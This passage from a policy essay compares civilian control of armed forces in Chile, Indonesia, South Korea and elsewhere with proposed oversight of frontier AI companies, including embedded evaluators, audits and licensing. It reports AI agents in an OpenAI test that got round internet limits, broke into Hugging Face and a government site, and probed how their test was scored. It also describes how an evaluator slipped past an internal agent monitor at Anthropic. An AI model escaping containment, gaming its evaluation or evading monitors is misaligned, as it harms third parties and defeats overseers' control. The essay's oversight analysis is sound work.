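Chile's military left power in a much stronger position than Spain's. Agüero (1988), in *Democracia en España y supremacía civil*, notes that Spain's armed forces were no longer governing directly when Franco died, so unlike South American militaries, they did not have to give up many political posts. Chile's General Augusto Pinochet had time to write the terms of his departure. His 1980 constitution reserved Senate seats for former commanders and protected serving ones from dismissal, and he remained head of the army until 1998. In May 1993, after an investigation into army payments to his son resurfaced, commandos in combat gear gathered near the presidential palace.

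Chile's armed forces also had their own income. A 1958 law, which Pinochet's government made more generous, eventually gave them 10 percent of the export revenue of Codelco, the state copper company, to buy weapons. The text of the law was secret until 2016. Congress could not withhold the payments, which came to more than $1 billion a year when copper prices were high. Because the amount depended on the price of copper, it was unrelated to how many tanks or aircraft Chile needed.

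In 2011 President Sebastián Piñera first proposed repealing Chile's Copper Law, which gave the armed forces a share of the state copper company's export revenue. In 2015 the magazine *The Clinic* reported that army personnel had used false invoices to steal some of this money. Congress repealed the law in 2019 and replaced it with a multiyear weapons fund inside the state budget.

*The Military Transition*, a review of Serra's 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that he considers money the best lever civilians have. Chile is a partial exception. A 2005 constitutional reform abolished the reserved Senate seats and restored the president's power to dismiss commanders, but Congress did not end the copper payments until 2019. Civilians can evidently establish political control without controlling all of the military's money. But the separate income made fraud easier to hide and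 left legislators with little say over which weapons the country bought.

### Indonesia's reversal

Indonesia's President Suharto, a former general, resigned in 1998 after 32 years in power. Under his doctrine of "dual function", the armed forces had a political role as well as a military one, and officers served as governors, ministers and managers of state companies. They also held 75 of the 500 seats in parliament. Reformers cut the number of reserved seats to 38 in 1999 and ended them in 2004. They also separated the police from the military, and a civilian became defense minister in 1999.

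A 2004 Indonesian law required officers to leave active service before taking most civilian jobs, with exceptions for ten ministries and agencies. It also required the government to take over the military's businesses within five years. Civilians had removed the armed forces from parliament, but the army kept much of its local influence through its regional commands, which reach down to the villages. Military courts also continued to try soldiers for ordinary crimes.

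Prabowo Subianto, a former special forces general and once Suharto's son-in-law, became Indonesia's president in October 2024. On March 20, 2025, parliament approved amendments that raised the number of ministries and agencies open to active officers from 10 to 14. The additions included the attorney general's office and the agencies for counterterrorism and disaster relief. Legislators had held some discussions behind closed doors at a luxury hotel in Jakarta. Students protested in several cities.

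The government replied that the amendments did not restore the dual function, since officers still had to leave the service before taking civilian jobs outside the listed agencies, and the law still barred them from politics and business. That is correct but incomplete. Officers' experience can be useful in disaster relief, but posting them to the attorney general's office is harder to justify, because its prosecutors may have to investigate the military. The government had also ignored the old limits in February 2025, when it put an active major general in charge of Bulog, the state food company, which was not on the list. It may add more agencies to the four it has just added, since it has already broken the rule and then expanded the exceptions.

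Spain and Indonesia both postponed some reforms. In Spain the same party stayed in power until 1996 and completed most of them. Indonesian governments lost interest once the military no longer threatened them, and several presidents found retired generals useful as allies.

### Martial law in South Korea

South Korea seemed to have completed its transition decades before 2024. No general had won the presidency since 1987, and in 1996 courts convicted two former presidents, both ex-generals, for their part in a 1979 coup. Then, on the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A decree banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly, and troops flew to the Assembly by helicopter.

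Several bodies that should have stopped Yoon failed to do so. The law required the cabinet to deliberate before he declared martial law, but ministers met for only about five minutes. The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, a retired general who had attended Yoon's high school, had proposed martial law and passed on the orders. The Defense Counterintelligence Command, which was supposed to protect the military from spies, sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission and ran teams assigned to detain politicians, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Counterintelligence Command to be dissolved in reform drive* (2026).

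At Kim's confirmation hearing in September 2024, opposition members of the Assembly had already asked him whether the government was preparing for martial law, and he dismissed the idea. They had no documents to prove him wrong, and the president could appoint him without the Assembly's consent.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. That night 190 of the Assembly's 300 members got into the building, some by climbing the fence. Staff blocked the doors with furniture, and crowds stood in the way of military vehicles. Many soldiers moved slowly or held back, and some commanders did not carry out their orders. At about 1 a.m. the members present voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in around 4:30. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a trial court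 sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

The constitutional rule gave everyone a clear test of who was acting legally. But it worked only because soldiers hesitated, which let members reach the chamber. A faster or more ruthless operation might have prevented the vote.

In July 2025 South Korea's National Assembly barred troops and police from entering its grounds under martial law without the speaker's permission. That month Ahn Gyu-back, a legislator, became the first defense minister in 64 years who had not been a general. He then broke up the counterintelligence command, which had about 3,000 staff. The Korea Herald's *South Korea's military counterintelligence command reform takes shape, concerns remain* (2026) describes the three bodies that replaced it at the end of July 2026. One gathers intelligence on spies, another inspects how units protect secrets, and the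 third, a unit of the ministry's Criminal Investigation Command, investigates crimes. The ministry also ended the old command's monitoring of political trends and its collection of intelligence on military personnel, which had given it influence over officers' careers.

Critics fear that the split will slow responses to espionage. If an employee of a weapons company leaks a design, one body may spot the contact with a foreign agent, another may trace how the file got out, and the third may make the arrest. That is a real drawback, but the old arrangement let one commander watch, inspect and investigate the same officers. Governments had renamed and reorganized the agency several times before, including after a 2018 scandal over an earlier plan for martial law, but kept those powers together.

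Oversight of the new bodies is the weaker part of the reform. According to Herald Business' *Defense Ministry moves to dissolve military counterintelligence command, restructure spy functions* (2026), outside officials will head their internal audit offices and a committee of civilian experts will monitor compliance. But the committee works directly under the defense minister, and the ministry must report major matters to Assembly committees only when they ask. In 2024 the minister was one of the main planners of martial law, so a committee that answered to him would probably have been of little use. The government also made the changes by presidential decree, which a later president could replace. The ministry promised to propose a law in 2026 that would define what counterintelligence staff may do and how to punish abuses.

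South Korea also exposes a gap in Serra's model, which is mainly about officers who resist elected leaders. Officers in Seoul helped save democracy by holding back when others endangered it by obeying the president. A US Air Force officer who reviewed Serra for Strategic Studies Quarterly criticized the lack of attention to elected presidents who politicize the armed forces, and gave Venezuela and Ecuador as examples.

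### Comparing countries

Transparency International, an anticorruption organization, compares defense institutions in its Government Defence Integrity Index. Researchers answer detailed questions about political, financial, personnel, operational and procurement risks in each country. Reviewers check the answers, and the organization converts them into scores from 0 to 100. The 2020 edition covered 86 countries, 62 percent of which fell into the bands for high to critical risk.

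The index is most useful for oversight because it scores formal powers separately from their use. For a defense committee, it covers legal authority, members' expertise, how actively they scrutinize the ministry, and whether the ministry acts on their recommendations. For outside auditors, it covers whether they are independent, publish their findings, and get a response. A country with strong laws can therefore score badly on practice, a gap that an overall score hides.

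The index is a limited measure of civilian control. Its answers depend partly on the researchers' judgment, and it measures the risk of corruption, not the amount. It also doesn't test whether a general would refuse an illegal order, which mattered most in Seoul.

Many African countries also publish military budgets that are too incomplete to show legislators what the army buys. A 2018 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that 45 of the 47 African countries it examined had put at least one official budget document online. But Dan Kuwali, a Malawian general, found that 28 of the 45 countries that publish a military budget do not list all their spending, according to ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command.

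### Inexperienced legislators and powerful ministries

In many African countries, 40 to 60 percent of legislators lose or leave their seats at each election, ADF reports. A new member of a defense committee may have only just learned to read the budget when the term ends, and most committees have few expert staff to help. Ken Opalo, a political scientist at Georgetown University, says the committees that work well build trust with military commanders. These committees risk deferring to the commanders, as the US Senate committee did over sexual-assault prosecutions.

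Even a determined legislator can get very little information about a military operation. In October 2023 a military raid in Garu, in northern Ghana, killed one man and put dozens of people in hospital. Parliament summoned the national security minister, and the member for Garu demanded a full investigation. The minister replied that he could not give a full account because the matter was before the courts.

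Serra thought the lack of civilian experts was one of the greatest obstacles to civilian control in Latin America. Governments without them tend to appoint retired officers, as South Korea did for six decades. To fill this gap, Spain relied on a small group of academics, diplomats and politicians who taught themselves about defense, partly by talking to sympathetic officers. After Spain joined NATO in 1982, Spanish civilians and officers also learned by working at the alliance's headquarters in Belgium.

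Albania's defense ministry has too much power. Neziri reports in *Democratic Control and Management System in the Armed Forces* that since 2008 the ministry has taken over almost all decisions on appointments, property and money. It both approves and spends the budgets of the main defense programs, so it largely checks itself. A 2014 law removed parliament's right to approve the defense budget separately. Neziri calls this civilian control without democratic control, and wants the generals to regain some authority over staff and spending. That might improve management, but it would do little for legislators, who would still rely on the government and the military for information.

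Albania joined NATO in 2009 despite these weaknesses. Allies and foreign donors can easily see whether a country has a ministry, a strategy or a committee, but they cannot easily see whether anyone obeys it. The United States spent close to $90 billion on Afghanistan's security forces and introduced planning and payroll systems modelled on its own. Commanders still collected pay for soldiers who did not exist, and the forces collapsed in 2021.

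Foreign training can also strengthen the military relative to civilians. Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley found in a 2017 article that countries whose officers received more US military training between 1970 and 2009 had a higher risk of coups. They argue that training gives officers skills and prestige without giving civilians anything comparable. Part of the correlation may arise because Washington trained more officers in unstable countries, though the researchers tried to account for this. Their finding is a good reason to train civilians too, which was the purpose of the program that paid for Bruneau's study of Spain. That program was funded by the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration shut down in 2025.

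### Institutions or political strength?

Bruneau gives much of the credit for Spain's success to institutions, particularly the defense ministry. Agüero puts more weight on the weakness of the armed forces when Franco died. They had no agreed plan, officers disagreed about how much change to accept, and the three services barely coordinated. Elections and referendums also showed that most Spaniards supported reform.

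The two scholars partly disagree about the facts, since Bruneau describes the armed forces as intact and overwhelmingly conservative. Both descriptions can be true, because most officers disliked the changes but did not agree on how to stop them, and too few joined the 1981 coup attempt for it to succeed.

The timing supports Agüero's argument. Spain created a defense ministry in 1977, but no law gave its minister clear authority over the chiefs until 1984. The government could pass that law because a coup had failed, its leaders were in prison and the Socialists had a large majority. Julio Busquets, a former officer whom Navajas Zubeldia quotes, thought it was possible because the top commanders distrusted politicians less than they had in 1979. The ministry alone had not been enough to establish that authority, although it gave later governments an institution to build on.

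Bruneau and Croissant describe the development of civil-military institutions as "path dependent", meaning that early choices are hard to reverse. This can weaken civilian control as well as strengthen it. In 1980, when Pinochet was strong, he wrote rules that protected his officers for another 25 years. South Korea's rule on ending martial law had been in its constitution since 1962, and the drafters of the democratic constitution kept it in 1987. The rule did not stop generals from using martial law in 1980, but it was still in the constitution when legislators were free enough to use it in 2024.

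These few cases cannot settle the question, because the countries that built strong institutions were often the ones where civilians had already won. They do suggest that reformers should act quickly after a failed coup or a large election victory, and put the most important powers into laws that are hard to change. Indonesia's reformers put limits on the jobs officers could hold into an ordinary law, and a friendly parliament amended it within months of Prabowo taking office.

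## Which designs could serve public oversight of AI developers

In the new democracies, civilians first had to establish their right to look inside the armed forces. Public oversight of the companies that build the most capable AI models is at a similar stage. As of December 2026, outsiders can see inside the leading American companies mainly because those companies have agreed to it.

In AI companies, as in armed forces, a small group of specialists controls a powerful technology and keeps much of its work secret, partly for good reasons, so outsiders struggle to check their claims. But officers answer to a defense minister or a president, while the head of an AI company answers to a board and investors. Congress does not vote on the companies' budgets either, so they never have to justify their work to it to get the next year's funding.

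A government may also want to misuse AI. Civilian leaders were responsible for the secret bombing of Cambodia and the NSA's warrantless surveillance, and an administration with similar aims could now use AI to read far more messages than human analysts could. An overseer of AI therefore needs to be independent of the president as well as the company, though most current proposals focus on the company.

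### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human help) got around limits on internet access during a test at OpenAI. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on July 20, according to the technical report it published in August.

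In most of the military scandals, somebody in authority knew about the misconduct and kept quiet. OpenAI apparently did not know, so it needed better monitoring, and a duty to report incidents would not have made it speak sooner.

OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The access involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and the government reportedly heard about it weeks after OpenAI knew. A legal deadline for disclosure would help in such a case. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees about a sensitive military operation within 48 hours. A California law requires AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, but to the state's emergency office rather than the victim.

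In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. No court has tested that claim yet, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not otherwise publish.

A one-off pilot inspection had already found weaknesses at Anthropic, a rival developer, though no incident had prompted it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. The evaluator attacked part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. It covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting removed the label. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored.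 Anthropic fixed it in less than a day.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They found that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the program that scored their test worked. But they could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the affected infrastructure. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

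Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to do embedded work itself, but the events support the argument. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether the company can contain its agents during testing.

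### What the companies promised and what they delivered

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started work on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models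 are built.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. So far METR is the only evaluator with these rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's program is much more limited. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to find behavior such as deception.

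Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

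The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. METR's first assessment covers only one training run, which is less than METR had proposed. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

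The rule about approved employees may be the most damaging. Germany's inquiry into its paratroopers began because servicewomen in another unit spoke privately to the parliamentary commissioner. The servicewomen might have said nothing if the commissioner had been required to involve the defense ministry first.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet other employees. It has also opened its systems further than American law seems to require. But Altman had already set a standard by promising employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, recalled seeing outside assessors negotiate over small improvements that fell well short of that access.

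### The six questions applied

Some other arrangements rest on a law or on commitments by several companies. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules on safety plans. In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord.

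The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission its own right to investigate companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. The Commission can demand documents, test the models itself and appoint outside experts to help. A scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model.

| | Pentagon inspector general | Embedded evaluators, as promised | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | EU AI Act |
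|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseer? | President, with Senate confirmation | Developer, by agreement | Developer | Developer, in practice | The Commission investigates itself |
| Who pays? | Congress | Depends on the agreement | Developer | Developer, in practice | EU budget |
| What may it see? | Department records | Roughly what internal risk staff see | Evidence of compliance with the act | What the developer agrees to show | Documents and the model, including its code |
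| Who can stop it? | Secretary of defense, on certain secret matters | Developer | Developer can change auditors but must have an audit | Developer | EU courts can overturn decisions |
| Who gets its findings? | Secretary and Congress | Developer, then the public after redactions | Developer, at least | Depends on the developer's arrangements | The Commission |
| What must follow from them? | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing automatic, but violations break state law | Nothing binding | The Commission can order changes, withdraw a model or impose fines |
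| Status in December 2026 | Working under a Trump appointee | METR at Anthropic; limited pilots at OpenAI | New, with no record to judge | Signed in September; voluntary | Powers began in August 2026 |

The developer chooses its own overseer in all three of the American arrangements for AI. The president can fire a Pentagon inspector general who displeases him, but the Pentagon cannot simply hire a replacement itself.

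The EU's powers are the strongest in the table, but they have gaps. The act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not stop a European government from misusing them. It also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model's escape during an internal test.

### Evaluators who stay

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, because models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits. The evaluators would examine how a company monitors and restricts its agents, and whether its models remain aligned with the goals their developers intended.

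Under this plan, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company would name a senior employee to answer for its response and publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Serious disputes would go to the board and eventually, if that failed, to a government body. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of going to the government could make companies less willing to join while the system is voluntary.

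Other industries already have resident inspectors. US law forbids companies to slaughter animals for meat unless a federal inspector is present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But METR lacks the protections that bank examiners have. Examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. Compulsory fees on banks pay for the main federal supervisor of national banks, so a bank cannot withhold the money over a finding it dislikes.

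Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also start to see problems as the staff do, much as congressional committees can adopt the military's view. Rotating evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they can take a job with the company reduce that risk. Both measures are difficult when so few people can do the work. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside the company could review the evaluators' findings instead.

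### An inspector general for a government AI project

Some American officials have proposed that the government build very powerful AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to oversee such a project but does not endorse building one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

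If the project were a defense contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it and take complaints from its staff. The Government Accountability Office could also review it, as it did the government's Covid-19 vaccine program. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has enough technical knowledge and suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Before each stage of development, a team separate from the people who want to proceed would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

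The most important proposal is a board with binding authority. Congress would create it, and the president would appoint technical experts to it with the Senate's approval. The board would decide whether the project could train a much larger model or put one to new internal uses. Before each step, the developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step was safe. The board would need more than a simple majority to approve the step. Any technical employee could briefly halt training, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

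This plan would give overseers more power than any military oversight body except Congress. But the inspector general would be a weak part of it. In a secret AI project, the defense secretary would have many chances to halt an inquiry on national security grounds. Trump's firings of inspectors general in January 2025 also showed how easily a president can remove them.

The board would judge only technical safety, and Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal does not address the danger of concentrated power. If the model reliably did what it was told and the president used it to track political opponents, the board could find nothing technically wrong with it. A state-led project would therefore need other institutions to control how the government used its AI, since the government would no longer depend on a company that might refuse to help.

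### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much it proves. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
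| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised chips |

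Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's continuing access at Anthropic probably puts the company beyond AAL-1.

The levels differ mainly in how far auditors rely on what the company tells them. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of it. A similar audit of the CIA's interrogation program would have relied on the agency's inaccurate briefings and might well have found nothing wrong.

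Auditors at the higher levels would also use compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computer chips. If the chips did far more work than the declared training runs needed, the company might have trained a model it had not disclosed. The Pentagon's auditors use similar reasoning when they search warehouses for equipment missing from the books. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason, as financial auditors do.

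These sums are small for companies of this size, and finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its independence matters a great deal.

### Who chooses the auditor

A government could get more auditors by licensing private organizations to compete for the work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, argued for this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the safety goals and license private regulators to meet them, and each AI company would have to hire one. Competition would reward regulators for finding cheaper and better methods. The government could revoke the license of a regulator that failed, so it would not need to match the companies' expertise in every detail.

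The weak point is that companies choose their regulator. A strict regulator risks losing customers to a lenient one, and because there are only a few frontier developers, losing even one could ruin it. Even public agencies can lose companies to more lenient ones. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and moved from one federal bank regulator to another that was widely considered more lenient. Congress abolished the second regulator after the financial crisis.

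The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

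The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model. But the same approach would suit AI audits, with developers paying into a fund and a public agency assigning the auditors. Illinois could amend SB 315 to do this without changing what the auditors examine. Because so few groups are qualified, the agency would sometimes have no real choice of auditor, but the developer could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

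### Replacing the power of the purse

Military funding runs out unless Congress renews it, whereas most regulation lets a company carry on until someone proves that it has broken a rule.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a one-year license to train or use the most powerful models. To renew it, a developer would have to satisfy the regulator, which could require an up-to-date audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when a company changes its systems enough to make the findings unreliable, and the license could lapse then too.

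Yearly licenses, like yearly budgets, could hold up harmless work if approval came late. Licensing would also give the government a way to punish a company that criticized the president or refused to build a surveillance tool. An independent commission should therefore decide on licenses, with a right of appeal to the courts. Congress would have to protect the commissioners better than it has protected inspectors general.

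Fines are easier to introduce but less effective. The EU can fine a model's maker up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion would risk a fine of at most $1.5 billion, and it might accept that rather than fall behind a rival. The threat of losing the European market is much stronger.

Congress could also use the annual defense law to require the Pentagon to buy AI only from companies that admit independent auditors. This would need no new agency, and companies that want defense contracts would have a good reason to comply. But a company could avoid the audits by declining the contracts, and the administration would decide how strictly to enforce the rule.

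### Could a few legislators oversee secret AI work?

Some AI work has to stay secret, because details of a model's security could help someone steal the model. Existing rules on secret programs cover only some of this work. If the Pentagon put an AI project into a special access program, the defense committees would normally hear about it 30 days before it started. But a security clearance gives a legislator no right to a private company's secrets, so Congress would need a subpoena or a new law to get them.

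A small group modelled on the Gang of Eight would probably fail. A legislator briefed privately on an AI model would be in much the same position as Jay Rockefeller was over the NSA's surveillance. To work, the group would need technical staff, the right to take notes, access to original records, members from both parties, and a rule against briefing only one party.

Even a well-staffed oversight group would be too slow to stop an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. Its job would be to make sure somebody inside the company or agency could shut a system down, and to find out afterward whether they did.

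Norway's EOS Committee, which can search the intelligence services' computers on its own initiative, is a better model for the inspections. A similar American body could inspect AI companies and the agencies that use their models, then report to a small committee of cleared legislators with the power to change laws and budgets. But the EOS Committee mainly checks whether the services have obeyed the law, so an American version would have little to enforce until Congress decided what companies and agencies may do with powerful AI.

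## Which designs could serve the boards of AI companies

A company's board of directors can replace the chief executive or stop a project without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But directors usually have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. They learn about the company mainly from the executives they supervise, much like a defense minister who hears only from the generals.

### What directors can see

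AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and describes two main dangers. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could sabotage the research it was helping with, including research on the safety of its successors. A few insiders could also gain a great deal of power without anyone outside the company noticing.

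Millions of people can complain about a released model, but only employees see an internal one, and they have signed confidentiality agreements. Outside complaints are therefore as weak a check on internal models as they are on secret military programs.

Directors normally see what management puts in the board papers, such as test scores, launch dates and a summary of serious incidents. They are unlikely to see which AI agents can change the training code, or what the monitoring system missed. Sometimes management doesn't know either. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board paper written in June could not have explained the traffic's significance.

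Directors may also be unaware of things that management knows. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what companies should report about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models. They give priority to four questions:

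- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The researchers wrote the list mainly for regulators and the public, but directors could ask the same questions. The last question may be the most useful to them because the answer includes a number. Even a director who cannot read code would notice if the share of the work that people check fell from 80 percent to 30 percent in a year.

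Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. California already requires large developers to send it quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York will require similar reports from January 2027. But CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* notes that no broad US rule makes companies disclose dangerous behavior they find in testing. The state rules may not last. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring safety plans or incident reports.

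Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports. Directors have the same difficulty unless someone who works for them can open the underlying records.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which approves the safety and release of new models, according to Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 commitments to Delaware's attorney general allow the committee to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

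A board that can only approve or block releases may step in late, because the company may use a model internally for months before asking to release it. Stix and colleagues point out that the 2025 version of OpenAI's written safety rules covered significant agents used only inside the company, as well as releases.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI under human control, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge the companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He can challenge technical claims that most directors would have to accept. But he is only a non-voting observer on the commercial company's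 board (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

Anthropic relies on a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and would have to work through the directors it chooses.

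The trust has not always used its full power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in early October that the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, who included Amodei, he would have decided the matter.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience in large organizations, but neither made his career in AI, so they need expert help to question what the company's researchers tell them.

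### Three military designs inside a company

Directors could get that help from company versions of three military bodies: the inspector general, the ombudsman and the civilian policy staff. One way to set them up would be:

| | Internal audit | Ombudsman | Directors' analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military model | Inspector general | Parliamentary commissioner | Civilian policy staff |
| Who appoints and removes its head? | Independent directors, for a fixed term; early removal only with written reasons | Independent directors, or a trust like Anthropic's; early removal only for misconduct or incapacity | The board's safety committee |
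| What records may it open? | All records, including logs; the most sensitive only in a secure room | Anything relevant to a complaint | Test results, risk assessments and internal objections behind any proposal to the board |
| Who could block it? | Only the safety committee, in writing and on security grounds | Nobody in management | Management could answer slowly, but the committee could refuse to vote until it did |
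| What does a finding trigger? | A fix or a written refusal within 30 days; for serious risks, a pause until the committee decides | A written reply within 30 days; unresolved cases go to the independent directors | A second opinion before the vote; directors must record why they reject it |

None of the three would run the company. The auditor's power to impose a temporary pause is the strongest in the table, and a Pentagon inspector general has no similar power. It seems justified for internal AI use because a dangerous training run could finish before the directors next met.

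### Options for internal audit

Internal auditors work for a company but report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks on AI companies mostly covered particular models and security measures. They found little evidence that anyone was checking how the companies governed themselves or whether they followed their own safety policies.

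The researchers distinguish between auditing a model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. If a company uses a model to review code, an audit of the model would test whether it might conceal a flaw, and an audit of the surrounding systems would test whether monitoring would catch it. An audit of governance would check whether the right person had approved this use, and on what evidence.

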